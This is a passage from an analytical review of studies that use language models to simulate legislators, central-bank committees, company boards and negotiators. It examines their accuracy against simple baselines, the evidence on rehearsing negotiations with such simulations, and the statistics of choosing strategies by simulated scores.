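*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament with Large Language Models* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) simulated how 710 members voted on 47 proposals from 2024, a total of 27,770 votes. Each persona listed the member's name, age, gender, birthplace, country, national party and European group (the alliance of national parties in which the member sits). Official summaries tend to praise a proposal, so the researchers described each one using speeches by the groups' representatives, with names and parties removed. Their best model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, had a stated training cutoff before the first of the votes,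 so it is less likely to have seen the results in training.

Their measure was the F1 score, which combines precision P, the share of predictions of a given vote that are right, with recall R, the share of real votes of that kind that the model finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The weighted F1 score averages the F1 scores for votes in favour, votes against and abstentions, weighted by how common each was. About 77% of the real votes were in favour. A program that always predicts "for" would have a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.87 for that vote and a weighted score of about 0.67 (0.87 × 0.77). The simulation scored 0.793. It almost never predicted an abstention, perhaps because members often abstain for tactical reasons, or because their national party and their European group disagree.

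Most of the improvement from using personas came from including the member's national party. A smaller version of Llama scored 0.681 when it had only the member's name, 0.722 when it also had the national party and 0.728 with the full persona. Simulated members of the same national party disagreed with one another almost as much as real ones did, but this doesn't show that the simulated dissenters were the members who dissented in reality.

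Kreutner and colleagues also replaced the speeches with versions that argued the opposite. Simulated members of the far-left and far-right groups changed their votes much more often than simulated centrists. Without a persona, the models voted roughly as the centre-left and liberal groups do, so they may have been less consistent when playing members whose politics differed from that default. Someone testing arguments on a simulated hardliner could mistake this inconsistency for a sign that the real one can be persuaded.

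Another European Parliament study, *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Yang, Han and Baldwin, 2025), gave models more information by including the speech each member had made in the debate on the proposal. It left out abstentions and tested the models on equal numbers of votes for and against, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Source of the prediction | Accuracy |
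|---|---|
| Random guess | 50.2% |
| GPT-4o with the topic and the member's gender | 50.4% |
| The group's most common vote in earlier data | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o with the member's own speech | 84.2% |
| The group's majority in the same vote | 88.3% |

GPT-4o, the best model, mostly inferred the member's position from the speech, and it made mistakes by reading superficially. One member called a policy's implementation disappointing and slow but urged colleagues to move forward together. GPT-4o predicted a vote against, but the member voted in favor. Someone who approaches a member before the debate won't have the speech. The bottom row uses the votes of the member's colleagues in the same ballot, so it isn't a real forecast. But groups often settle their line beforehand, and anyone who knew it could do better than the model by assuming that every member would follow it.

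Simulated members of the US House of Representatives have matched real members' votes about 92% of the time. *Political Actor Agent* (Li, Gong and Jiang, 2024) gave each of 432 simulated members a profile with biographical facts, constituency details, bills the member had sponsored and 20 past votes. The model assessed each bill against what the member thought best, what constituents wanted and what party leaders wanted. Simulated leaders voted first, and the other members saw the results before voting.

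The best earlier method, which learned from voting records and social media, reached 86.5% accuracy with little training data and 91.7% with three times as much. The simulations scored about 92% in both cases, so their main advantage was with members who have short records, such as the newly elected. When the researchers swapped the names of members with opposing views, accuracy fell by less than two points, which suggests that the model relied on the profiles and little on what it already knew about the members.

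The paper doesn't report how well a plain party-line rule would have done. Members of the same American party vote together so often that the rule might have come close to 92%, and the study's experiments suggest the same. Removing the basic facts about each member, which include party, lowered accuracy to 82.9%, and removing the step in which leaders vote first lowered it to 80.7%. Removing the details of the constituency lowered it by only about one point. Some of the votes were also easy to predict, such as the paper's worked example, a bill for a commemorative coin to mark the 250th anniversary of the Marine Corps.

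The simulated member in that example gives a reason from each of the three angles, and a user could be tempted to build a strategy on those reasons. They may be wrong even if the vote is correct. Kreutner and colleagues noticed that their models sometimes drew on a politician's real life to argue plausibly for a position the politician hadn't taken. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, had six models reconstruct the official justifications for 15 Romanian law proposals. The models did well on standard material, such as laws that put European directives into effect, but invented convincing reasons for politically unusual proposals, which are the ones a lobbyist is more likely to need help with.

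### When one vote decides

A simulation can predict individual votes accurately but decisions very poorly. Suppose a simulation of a seven-director board correctly predicts that three directors will vote for a merger and three against, but has only a 50% chance of predicting the seventh vote. On average, it gets 6.5 of the seven votes right, or about 93%, but it predicts the board's decision correctly only half the time.

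If the six certain votes split five to one, the simulation still gets about 93% of the votes right, but it predicts the decision correctly every time. To judge how often a simulation will predict the decision, a buyer therefore needs to know how close the votes were as well as what share of them it got right. Vote accuracy is least informative for closely divided boards, which are the ones most worth rehearsing for. A user facing the evenly split board already knows that the seventh director will decide the outcome, and the simulation doesn't help predict her vote.

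### Agents that debate and vote

Members of a board or committee might make up their minds during the meeting. To capture this, some researchers run a separate simulation, or agent, for each member and let the agents respond to one another. *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs for Monetary Policy* (Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa, 2025) describes this procedure mathematically for the Federal Open Market Committee, whose 12 voting members set the main American interest rate at eight scheduled meetings a year.

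In the first round, agent i chooses a vote zᵢ (raise, hold or lower) from a probability distribution that depends on a text about the economy x, a set of statistics v and the agent's assigned belief bᵢ:

zᵢ(0) ~ P(z | x, v, bᵢ)

In each later round, the agent also sees Z(t−1), the votes and justifications that all the agents gave in the previous round:

zᵢ(t) ~ P(z | x, v, bᵢ, Z(t−1))

The debate ends when the agents agree. If they still disagree after ten rounds, the majority wins. Two of the seven agents are hawks, who worry most about inflation and favour higher rates; two are doves, who worry more about growth and jobs; and three are neutral. None of them is a copy of a real official.

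*MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024) took its agents through five stages of a Federal Open Market Committee meeting and aimed to match the behaviour of the committee's real members. *FedSight AI* (2025) has the most impressive headline figure, having correctly predicted 93.75% of the committee's decisions in 2023 and 2024.

### Testing the 93.75%

*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses five agents. An analyst works out what financial markets expect, and an economist drafts three options, usually for looser, neutral and tighter policy. The other three agents act as committee members, who read the economic data and reports, debate the options and vote. These members represent types of official, which the researchers found by grouping past officials by traits such as their views on inflation and their years on the committee. So even if the system scored perfectly, a user could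 not use it to find out which real official was wavering.

There were only 16 scheduled meetings in those two years, so 93.75% means 15 correct predictions. With so few meetings, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to almost 100%. The one wrong prediction got the direction of the change right but its size wrong. The 93.75% result came from the best of three versions, which made the agents reason in short drafts. The other two each predicted 14 meetings correctly.

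The committee left the rate unchanged at nine of the 16 meetings, so always predicting no change would have been right 56% of the time. Predicting that the committee will repeat its previous decision is a better simple rule, because interest rates tend to move in the same direction several times in a row. The table applies both rules to the committee's published decisions and compares the results with those Hou and colleagues report.

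| Method | Correct direction (of 16) | Correct size as well |
|---|---|---|
| FedSight, best version | 16 | 15 |
| Repeat the previous decision | 12 | 10 |
| Random forest (a conventional statistical method) | 10 | not reported |
| Always predict no change | 9 | 9 |
| Linear regression | 5 | not reported |

FedSight still performs best, but its lead is smaller than the comparison with the two statistical methods suggests, because both methods did worse than repeating the previous decision. Linear regression also did worse than always predicting no change.

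Hou and colleagues don't report how often the market's favourite outcome was correct, which is the most important comparison. Traders buy and sell contracts whose prices imply a probability for each possible decision, and FedSight's analyst agent passed these probabilities to the rest of the system. By the time the committee meets, market prices usually favour the right decision, partly because officials hint at it in public. If the market's favourite was also correct at 15 of the 16 meetings, the simulated debate didn't make the forecast more accurate.

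Leakage could also have helped. FedSight ran on GPT-4o, whose training data ends in October 2023 according to OpenAI, and the committee had held six of the meetings by then. Hou and colleagues respond that their agents reason from the data supplied for each meeting, and that these agents did better than models that relied on what they had learned in training. This is somewhat reassuring, but an agent could use the supplied data and also remember the outcome. FedSight's perfect score on the 2018 meetings, where MiniFed reached 75%, is even weaker evidence, because all of those decisions were made years before GPT-4o's training data ends.

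Takano and colleagues set a harder test. They chose 60 meetings between 2000 and 2025 at which the decision differed from the ones before and after it, so repeating the previous decision would never have been right. Their agents, which ran on the smaller GPT-4o-mini and did not receive market probabilities, predicted 31 of the 60 decisions correctly, one more than always predicting "hold" would have. The agents never predicted a rise when the committee cut rates, or a cut when it raised them, but they correctly predicted only four of the 15 cuts.

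This result also suggests that leakage doesn't guarantee high scores. Most of those meetings took place before GPT-4o-mini's training cutoff, and the model still got almost half of them wrong. FedSight's success may be due more to easier meetings and market prices than to memorized outcomes.

Central banks could also use simulation to rehearse their messages. In *Interpreting the Interpreter*, Collodel (2026) had 30 simulated traders with different temperaments read the transcripts of 293 European Central Bank press conferences and forecast interest rates. The more the simulated traders disagreed, the more the real market tended to swing the next day, with a correlation of about 0.5 for medium- and long-term rates. The relationship also held for press conferences from 2025 onwards, which Collodel treats as unseen by the model.

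Collodel proposes that officials test alternative wordings this way before they publish a statement, but a correlation of 0.5 across real press conferences doesn't show that this would work. Traders and simulations may both disagree more during a financial crisis, whatever the statement says, so a calmer draft might reduce the simulated disagreement without reducing disagreement among traders. A direct test would compare traders' reactions to several wordings of the same news, but a central bank can publish only one.

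### Does the debate help?

Debate helped somewhat in the study by Takano and colleagues, where the average F1 score across the three possible decisions was 0.476 with debate and 0.415 when the agents voted once without seeing one another's views. Debate also brought the agents closer to agreement. They cast 234 of their 420 votes for "hold" before it and 296 after it, although Takano and colleagues write in their conclusion that debate weakened the bias towards "hold". After debate, even the strongest dove voted to hold at 46 of the 60 meetings. Real committees seek consensus too, but nobody checked whether these agents converged when the real officials did.

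A larger test found no benefit from dividing the work among agents. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark called GPS-Bench, renamed PolicyCast in a later version of the paper. In one task, models predicted which of 34 kinds of organisation, such as chipmakers or leading AI labs, a policy would help or harm. The researchers either asked about all 34 in a single prompt or gave each kind its own agent, then compared the predictions with judgements that another model had extracted from published expert analyses.

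The single prompt did better with all three models that Le and colleagues tried. Its F1 score for whether a policy helped or harmed an organisation, averaged over the two possible answers, was 0.07 to 0.12 higher. Letting the agents read one another's answers and revise their own changed the score by at most 0.02. Le and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from considering all the organisations together, and that sharing answers afterwards doesn't make up for considering them separately. In longer conversations, of 20 rounds on 20 policies, private messages lowered one model's score by 0.09. Formal debate left it unchanged, mainly because the agents hardly ever revised their answers.

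The benchmark doesn't include committee votes, and conversation may matter more to an official's decision than to a policy's effects. Still, a thousand talking agents may not predict better than one well-informed prompt. A simple rule was also hard to beat at predicting which of 99 bills would pass. A model that read each bill's text scored 0.80, where 0.5 is chance, while a rule based only on whether the bill was before the US Congress scored 0.86. Adding earlier events in each bill's history to the model's input raised its score to 0.89.

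Le and colleagues also took 121 cases in which a simulated organisation had accepted another's proposal and restarted the recipient from the same point under different conditions. The recipient took the proposed action 5.8% of the time without the proposal and 35.5% of the time with the full persuasive pitch. When the researchers mentioned the action as an option without arguing for it, the figure was 40.5%. The difference between the last two figures could be chance, but the pitch added no detectable benefit over mentioning the option. Someone who rehearsed the pitch without this comparison would have credited the argument with an effect that came from naming the option.

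Convincing dialogue can hide such problems. In simulations of the 2022 American export controls on semiconductors, no organisation changed its recorded position, though some of the written summaries described shifts in position. Le and colleagues cite a review of 35 studies of simulated societies. In 15 of them, the researchers judged their simulations only by whether they seemed plausible.

Military wargames allow a stricter comparison, because experts and simulations can play the same scenario. They are also closer than votes to the questions an analyst might put to the CIA's simulated leaders. Older projects such as *WarAgent* (2023) simulated the world wars, whose outcomes would be in any model's training data. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) used a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and compared teams drawn from 214 national security experts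 with simulated teams. Their choices were broadly similar, but they differed on individual actions, and the simulated teams could be more aggressive. When the models simulated a discussion among the players before choosing actions, the players got along implausibly well. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A committee simulation that ignores its members' characters can't help anyone decide whom to approach, though today's models are much stronger and may play such roles better.

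### Company boards

Boards mostly vote in private, which makes imitations of them hard to check. The best-publicised experiment tested how well AI agents perform as a board, rather than how closely they imitate a real one. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, a journal article summarised by the business school INSEAD, describes this work by researchers at INSEAD and the Wharton School in Pennsylvania. Human groups and a board of AI agents discussed the same business case, and evaluators scored them on eight criteria. The AI board did significantly better on decision quality, use of evidence, inclusiveness and plans for carrying decisions out. The human groups lost focus, repeated themselves and overlooked data.

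The experiment compared the quality of human and AI boards but didn't test whether the AI board could predict a particular human board's decisions. The qualities that earned the AI board high marks would make it a poor copy of a real one. If real directors overlook a table on page 40, a simulation has to overlook it too, or it will raise objections they never would and miss the ones they do raise. The authors recommend AI boards for testing options and revealing blind spots, neither of which requires resembling a real board.

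An AI director might be easy to copy. The same article reports that Kazakhstan's national wealth fund appointed an AI system called SKAI as a voting director in October 2025. Anyone with access to the same model, instructions and documents could test proposals on a near-duplicate of SKAI before the meeting.

A company could test simulations of its human directors by giving them the same papers as the directors before each meeting, recording their predicted votes and comparing these with the minutes. Two natural baselines would be to predict that the board approves whatever management proposes, and that every director votes with the chair. Boards approve most proposals, so these baselines would score highly, and the company might wait years for enough contested votes to show whether the simulations were any better.

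## Do simulated negotiators behave like real ones, and does practice against them help?

A simulation might help a negotiator by predicting what the other side will do, or by providing practice that improves the negotiator's skill. Either benefit is possible without the other. A job applicant can get better at answering hard questions by practising with a friend who has never met the interviewer, and a tenant who correctly predicts the lowest rent her landlord will accept can profit from that without practising.

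### Negotiations that never end in a deal

People concede late, misjudge their own strength and settle for imperfect deals. A model has to reproduce this behavior to predict how a negotiation will go. Andric (2026), in *Diversity Without Fidelity*, calls a model that reproduces it a "sampler" and a model that looks for the best move a "solver". AI companies offer reasoning modes, in which a model thinks privately before answering, to make their models better solvers. Andric tested whether turning on reasoning also makes a model a better sampler.

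The test used three invented negotiations over a regulation. In the first, a financial authority, two banks, a trade association and a public interest group negotiate limits on trading. In the second, the industry is united, and the third is about emergency electricity cuts. Five agents share 15 turns, about three each. On each turn, an agent supports, opposes, concedes, makes a counter-proposal or leaves, and gives a short reason. The agents know the authority will decide whatever they leave unresolved. A fixed rule counts a run as an agreement if at least two parties keep conceding towards the end, or if nearly everyone supports the proposal.

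Andric ran four model families, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2, 15 times in each setup. In some runs the agents kept private notes under five headings: their own concessions, the others' concessions, the state of the talks, their assessment of their opponents and the open issues.

| Negotiators | Runs that ended in agreement |
|---|---|
| Models without notes, reasoning off | 1 of 180 |
| Models without notes, reasoning on | 0 of 135 |
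| Models that wrote structured notes | 141 of 180 |
| Simple program that concedes as time runs out | 14 of 15 |
| Simple program that never concedes | 0 of 15 |

Reasoning changed how some of the negotiations looked but not how they ended. Andric measured variety with normalised entropy, which here is 0 if the agents always do the same thing and 1 if they use all five actions equally. In the electricity negotiation, DeepSeek with reasoning scored 0.54, about as high as models with notes. Each of its 15 runs took a different course, and in 14 of them at least one agent resisted at first and later made concessions, but none of the 15 reached agreement. GPT-5.2 with reasoning made a counter-proposal on every turn of every run. The bargaining in the DeepSeek transcripts is lively enough that a reader could easily miss that the ending never varied.

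The agents failed to reach agreements when given more room to write, free-form reflection, general notes, a higher temperature or a ready-made summary of who had softened their position. To reach agreement, they apparently had to write notes on the negotiation themselves.

The study did not test people under the same rules, which limits what it shows about how closely the agents match real negotiators. The agents lose nothing by holding out, and three turns each leaves little time for repeated concessions, so people might often fail to agree too. The program that concedes shows that a deal was possible, but Andric wrote it to concede. Still, it is hard to believe that people would fail 314 times out of 315. In negotiated rulemaking, the American practice on which Andric modelled the scenarios, the parties reach full consensus in roughly a third of proceedings. In the runs with notes, Gemini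 and DeepSeek agreed in 84 of 90, which looks unrealistically high. Someone using such a simulation to predict whether a coalition will hold could get either answer, depending on five headings in the prompt.

### Knowing what the other side wants

Even an accurate picture of the other side is useful only to someone who can turn it into a better deal. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had two agents negotiate the sale of a car over ten terms, such as price, delivery date, colour and warranty. Each agent had private weights for the terms, which determined the value U it placed on a deal. The researchers rescaled that value to run from 0, the point at which the agent would walk away, to 1, its ideal deal:

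rescaled value = (U − U_walk-away) / (U_ideal − U_walk-away)

In some negotiations, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other's priorities. When only the buyer had the other's list, the buyer's average result rose only slightly, from 0.650 to 0.666. When only the seller had one, the seller's result fell from 0.446 to 0.402 and the buyer's rose to 0.719. The seller's loss is small enough to be due to chance, but a competent seller should have gained from the list.

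In their written reasoning, the agents identified the other side's priorities with about 70% accuracy by the middle of the negotiation. Sellers then used this knowledge to please the buyer, giving up their own preferred model or interior without getting a higher price in return. The final price depended mostly on the first price anyone named. Deals were no more efficient when agents had to write down what they would give and what they wanted for it before each offer.

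The study used Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, which are now well behind the best models. A human negotiator might also make better use of the same list, but Cosentino and colleagues didn't test this. Still, their results are a reason not to let the model that analyses a director also choose the strategy for approaching her.

### Too polite and too helpful

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) directly compares simulated people with real ones in customer service. In the study, 451 people played airline or shop customers and asked an AI agent for help across 165 tasks. Then 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent.

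GPT-4o was polite on 49.0% of its turns and people on 15.3%. Only 1.0% of its turns were short, compared with 29.0% of theirs. The researchers scored each such feature by

similarity = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the model's rate and H the human rate, so GPT-4o's politeness scores about 48 out of 100. An overall index combined these scores with measures of how often the agent succeeded and how customers rated it. The best model reached 76.0 on the index, while groups of people compared with one another reached 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers.

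Simulated customers also volunteered information that people mentioned only when asked, and they complained less when something went wrong. This made the agent's job easier, and it succeeded up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers, compared with 63.6% with people. The gap with real customers is probably larger, because the human participants were paid to play a role and had no real problem to be angry about.

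Another comparison, *Lost in Simulation* (2026), found polite expressions in 39.2% of simulated customers' turns and 19.9% of people's. Simulated meetings are also too harmonious. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026), Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues had three models continue 300 real meetings and debates for 30 turns each. The models produced far fewer interruptions, misunderstandings, evasive answers and similar behaviours than people did in the real continuations.

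In negotiations with people, too, models may tend to concede on trades when a human would hold out, according to a finding by Qian and colleagues cited in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026). Models also ask fewer questions that reveal what the other side needs. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), active listening and empathetic probing made up 30% of people's strategies but less than 5% of any model's.

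Andric's agents had the opposite fault and almost never settled. The direction of the error depends on the model, the number of parties and the rules, so a user can't correct a simulation by assuming that the real person will be, say, a third more stubborn. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) recommends running many negotiations between AI agents and using a smaller number with people to correct the results.

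### Practice with and without feedback

Practice against simulated negotiators may still help despite these errors. In *ACE*, Shea, Kallala and colleagues (2024) built a negotiation coach and tested it on 390 Americans recruited online, of whom 374 gave valid responses. Every participant bargained with a chatbot, first over the price of a used car and then over the rent for a summer sublet. Participants played the buyer and then the tenant, so a lower price was better for them.

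The coach, ACE, looked for eight mistakes that business school classes teach negotiators to avoid, and checked most of them with a formula or a simple yes-or-no question. For example, bargainers often end up near the midpoint between their opening offers, so if the seller has already named a price, the midpoint between that price and the buyer's first offer should be no higher than the buyer's target. A buyer who hopes to pay $12,000 for a car priced at $14,000 should therefore open at $10,000 or less. After the car negotiation, ACE explained each mistake and rewrote the buyer's message to fix it. A second group received comments from GPT-4 that didn't use these rules, and a third received no comments.

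| Feedback after the first task | Average car price | Average sublet price |
|---|---|---|
| None | $12,948 | $7,827 |
| General comments from GPT-4 | $12,889 | $7,751 |
| ACE | $12,891 | $7,528 |

The groups did about equally well on the car, but those coached by ACE then paid $299 less for the sublet than those without feedback, a saving of nearly 4%. With prices from both tasks on a common scale, the ACE group improved by 0.38 standard deviations, while the other two groups didn't improve significantly.

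All three groups negotiated twice, so repetition can't explain the difference between them. The experiment is weaker evidence on whether repetition alone helps, because no group negotiated the sublet without practising first, and comparing the two rounds depends on how the researchers put a car price and a rent on one scale. General comments from a capable model helped less than specific ones, which matters to anyone who plans to chat with a simulated official and then ask how it went.

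Participants also faced a bot in the second task, and its design may have favoured the coached group. GPT-4 conceded its lowest price too quickly, so Shea and colleagues gave the bot a false limit and relaxed it over several turns. This rewarded longer negotiation, and coached participants negotiated for longer in the second task. A human landlord might have responded to the same persistence by finding another tenant.

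### Practice before facing a person

An older experiment, reported in *Rehearsal* (Shaikh and colleagues, 2023), did end with participants facing a human opponent. The researchers recruited 40 people online to learn a method for resolving conflicts that favours appealing to both sides' interests over insisting on rights or using threats and other forms of power. Everyone received a four-minute video and a list of strategies. Half also practised on up to three simulated conflicts with GPT-4, which suggested alternative messages and showed how the other person might respond to each.

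All 40 participants then argued for ten turns each with a researcher, who played the other party in a new conflict and didn't know who had practised. Those who had practised appealed to interests an average of 3.0 times, compared with 1.5 for the others, and used power 1.0 times, compared with 2.9. They also scored higher on a quiz about the strategies (13.8 out of 20, compared with 11.3), but that difference could be due to chance.

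This is the best evidence here that practice with a simulation changes how people behave towards a real person. But the practice group also had extra training time and feedback, which may explain part of the change. Shaikh and colleagues counted the strategies people used but didn't measure whether they got what they wanted, and they tested people immediately after training.

Later trials are less encouraging. In *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (Duddu, Min and colleagues, 2025), 267 people each prepared to ask a boss for a raise, a promotion or time off, using a specialised AI coach called Trucey, ordinary ChatGPT or a written handbook. Users described their supervisor's personality to Trucey, which matched the answers to a stored profile and played a boss of that type. It is the closest of these tools to a simulation of a particular person.

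On a five-point scale, fear of negotiating fell by 0.19 with Trucey and 0.10 with the handbook, and rose by 0.14 with ChatGPT. Trucey's advantage over ChatGPT was small and only borderline significant, and its advantage over the handbook was negligible. The handbook increased people's sense of empowerment more than Trucey did, and they found it easier to use. *AI-Mediated Negotiation* (2026) concluded that people wanted an overview before specific advice, while Trucey delivered its guidance piece by piece. Nobody in the study went on to negotiate, so the results show how people felt about negotiating but not whether they got better at it.

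Duddu and colleagues also interviewed 15 people, six of whom rejected rehearsal with an AI outright. They said it couldn't reproduce the uncertainty of a real conversation, in which they might panic or freeze. One said the simulation "pissed me off". The sample was small, nearly all Asian and mostly in technology jobs, so we can't tell from it how common this view is. But the objection is reasonable, because staying calm with a chatbot isn't practice at staying calm with a boss.

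*Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of bargaining among several people, tested an AI coach that advises people during a negotiation rather than a practice opponent. The coach produced no significant gain for groups or individuals. Teachers are using AI opponents regardless. *PieArena* (2026) describes 89 negotiations between students and an AI agent in the last lecture of a course, and another 55 as a final assignment.

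### When the opponent is too easy

Sycophancy can spoil practice even if the user only wants to improve. Suppose a simulated boss grants 90% of well-argued requests for a raise and 80% of badly argued ones. If a user thinks her request is equally likely to be either, a yes should raise her estimate that it is well argued from 50% to only 53% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8)). If she takes the yes at face value, she will go into the real meeting overconfident and with no practice at responding to a refusal. A boss who grants 60% of well-argued requests and 10% of badly argued ones would be more informative, because a yes would raise her estimate to 86%. Her estimate should stay at 50% if the boss refuses every request or grants every request.

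The ACE experiment suggests that people can easily feel they have improved, whether or not they have. Participants without feedback rated their improvement almost as highly as the coached group did (4.17 and 4.34 on average), but only the coached group got significantly better prices. Asking the simulation to rate a person's performance may make the problem worse. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 rated the customer service agent higher overall than people did, by 18% of the rating scale.

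Telling the model to be tougher has worked poorly. Duddu and colleagues set up Trucey's simulated boss to be mean and resistant, but some interviewees still found it too agreeable and asked for stricter pushback. Kamoi and colleagues gave models a list of difficult behaviours found in real meetings and told them to include these at realistic rates, but the models overdid them. Fine-tuning on real conversations mostly produced too much repetition and redundancy. When Zhou and colleagues tried a more realistic customer prompt on 50 tasks, some features moved closer to human behaviour, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

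Some attempts to make simulated customers more realistic have partly succeeded. In *Lost in Simulation*, telling them to be less polite narrowed the gap with real people for some groups. *TRACER* (2026) reports that a small model trained to play customers revealed information gradually, as people do, while Gemini and Doubao models often revealed too much at once. Neither result involves an opponent who has something to lose by agreeing.

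More elaborate controls seem to work better than a simple instruction. Shaikh and colleagues found that GPT-4 with a plain prompt began offering solutions before the user had done anything to earn them. When they had it rate before each reply how close the conflict was to being resolved, its replies were too stubborn and stayed angry whatever the user tried. The version they kept first identified the strategy in the user's message, then updated the rating and chose a response. Two of the researchers ranked this version most realistic in a blind comparison. ACE's changing price limit is a similar control, since the software sets how far the bot can concede.

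Such controls make an opponent harder to beat, but not necessarily more like the real one. In the moot court study, the simulated justices were tougher than the real ones but missed glaring problems. None of these experiments tested whether a tougher bot, with everything else the same, teaches people more than an easy one.

### Real negotiations

None of the studies here measured whether practice with a simulation improved the result of a real, high-stakes negotiation. Shaikh and colleagues came closest by testing participants against a live human opponent, but the participants had nothing to lose, and the opponent was a researcher following a script that rewarded repeated cooperation. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the effect lasts. The studies also don't show that making the opponent resemble a particular person helps. Trucey combined personality matching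 with its coaching method, so the comparison with ChatGPT can't isolate the effect of the matching.

Pay negotiations would allow a proper test of whether practice helps. An employer or union could find several hundred people who are about to ask for a raise and randomly assign them to prepare with a handbook, a generic simulated boss or a simulation of their own boss, then compare their salaries a few months later. The difference between the last two groups would show whether simulating the specific person matters. Such a test would be much harder to run for a takeover bid or an approach to a regulator, because there are few comparable cases and the people involved would rarely agree to random assignment.

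## How much does a strategy improve when it is tested on many simulations?

People who practise against a simulation usually rehearse one or two conversations. A computer can write thousands of arguments, try each on a simulated director and keep the one with the highest score. The benefit depends on how many arguments it tries, how much they differ in quality, and how accurately the scores predict each argument's effect on the real director.

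Suppose there are N candidate strategies whose true values have a standard deviation of s. Let r be the correlation, across strategies, between simulated score and true value. If both follow a bell curve, using the highest-scoring strategy instead of a random one gains, on average,

gain = r × s × E(N)

E(N) is the expected highest value among N random draws from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100, 3.24 for 1,000 and 3.85 for 10,000. The winning strategy's score will be about E(N) standard deviations above the average score, but its true value will be only about r × E(N) standard deviations above the average true value.

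Animal breeders have long used the same relationship, because the calves of the heaviest cattle inherit only part of their parents' extra weight. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) applies the relationship to language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the versions that score best.

Testing 10 strategies with an r of 0.8 gives an expected gain of about 1.23s. Testing 10,000 strategies with an r of 0.2 gives only about 0.77s, about the same as testing 10 with an r of 0.5. At an r of 0.2, a user would need to test more than a billion strategies to reach 1.23s. An adviser who knows the director well and thinks up ten approaches could therefore do better than a huge search with a poor simulation.

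Even these figures overstate the benefit of a large search. The formula treats the strategies as independent, but a model's 10,000 drafts will probably include many rewordings of the same few ideas.

### Why more runs stop helping

A simulated score can be wrong in two ways. Run noise changes each time, because the model draws its words at random. Bias stays the same, as when a simulated director always likes pitches that mention jobs and the real one doesn't care. Let e be the standard deviation of the noise in one run, b the standard deviation of the bias across strategies, and m the number of runs averaged for each strategy. If the errors are unrelated to the true values,

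r = s / √(s² + b² + e²/m)

Only the noise term shrinks as the number of runs, m, grows. If s and b are both 1 and e is 2, r is 0.41 with one run, 0.65 with ten and 0.70 with 100, and more runs cannot raise it above 0.71.

A user with a fixed budget has to divide it between trying more strategies and running each one more often. For 10,000 runs and the same values of s, b and e, the formulas give:

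| Strategies | Runs of each | r | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.71 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.70 | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.65 | 2.09 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.41 | 1.57 |

Using ten times as many runs, to test 10,000 strategies ten times each, would raise the best gain from 2.09 to 2.49. Removing the bias instead would raise it to 2.74 with no extra runs.

Nobody has measured b for a simulation of a real director, but it is unlikely to be small. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) used digital twins running on GPT-5.4 to estimate how opt-in and opt-out wording changes people's choices about organ donation and green energy. Instead of sampling answers, it used the probability the model assigned to each one, which removes run noise about as well as running each twin endlessly. Even twins that had the participants' full records gave substantially biased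 estimates of both effects.

Running a simulation on different models is a better check on bias than rerunning it on one. Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship*, simulated users for twelve industry partners. In a simulated workplace survey, changing the model altered the answers more than rerunning the same model did, so someone who only reran one model would have underestimated the uncertainty in the results.

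A thousand simulated directors that all run on the same model share its bias, so they may provide little more information than one. Averaging several models reduces only the part of the bias that differs between them. If half the variance in their biases is shared and the rest is independent, averaging five models raises the ceiling on r from 0.71 to 0.79. If nine-tenths is shared, the ceiling rises only to 0.72. The models in the ChangeMyView study tended to make the same mistakes, so the shared part may well be large.

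An error that is the same for every strategy doesn't change their ranking, but it may lead the user to approach the person or institution when it would be better not to.

### Correlation across people is a different measure

The r in the selection formula is calculated across many strategies aimed at the same person. Survey studies of digital twins usually report a different r. For example, the correlation of up to 0.590 that Kinzinger and Hartmann report for their German panel is calculated across people who answer the same question.

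Either correlation can be high while the other is low. A simulation might correctly identify which of ten directors is most open to a merger but fail to predict which argument would persuade her. It might also rank arguments well because some work better on almost everyone, even if it contains no information specific to her.

Hewitt and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 for survey experiments, which is closer to the r needed here because it compares treatments. But those treatments came from many unrelated experiments, so r would probably be much lower for a user choosing among 50 drafts of one letter to one minister.

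The distinction also affects how much personal data improves the choice. Suppose half the variance in the arguments' true value comes from their general appeal and half from the director's own tastes. A generic simulation that judges general appeal perfectly has an r of 0.71, and using it to choose the best of 100 arguments gains 1.77s. Suppose a twin also captures a tenth of the variance due to her tastes, about the share of person-by-item signal that Ahn and colleagues found in survey answers. Then r rises to 0.74 and the gain to 1.86s, so her data adds only about 5%. The real figure could be higher or lower, because survey answers may be a poor guide to reactions.

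### The winning score is too high

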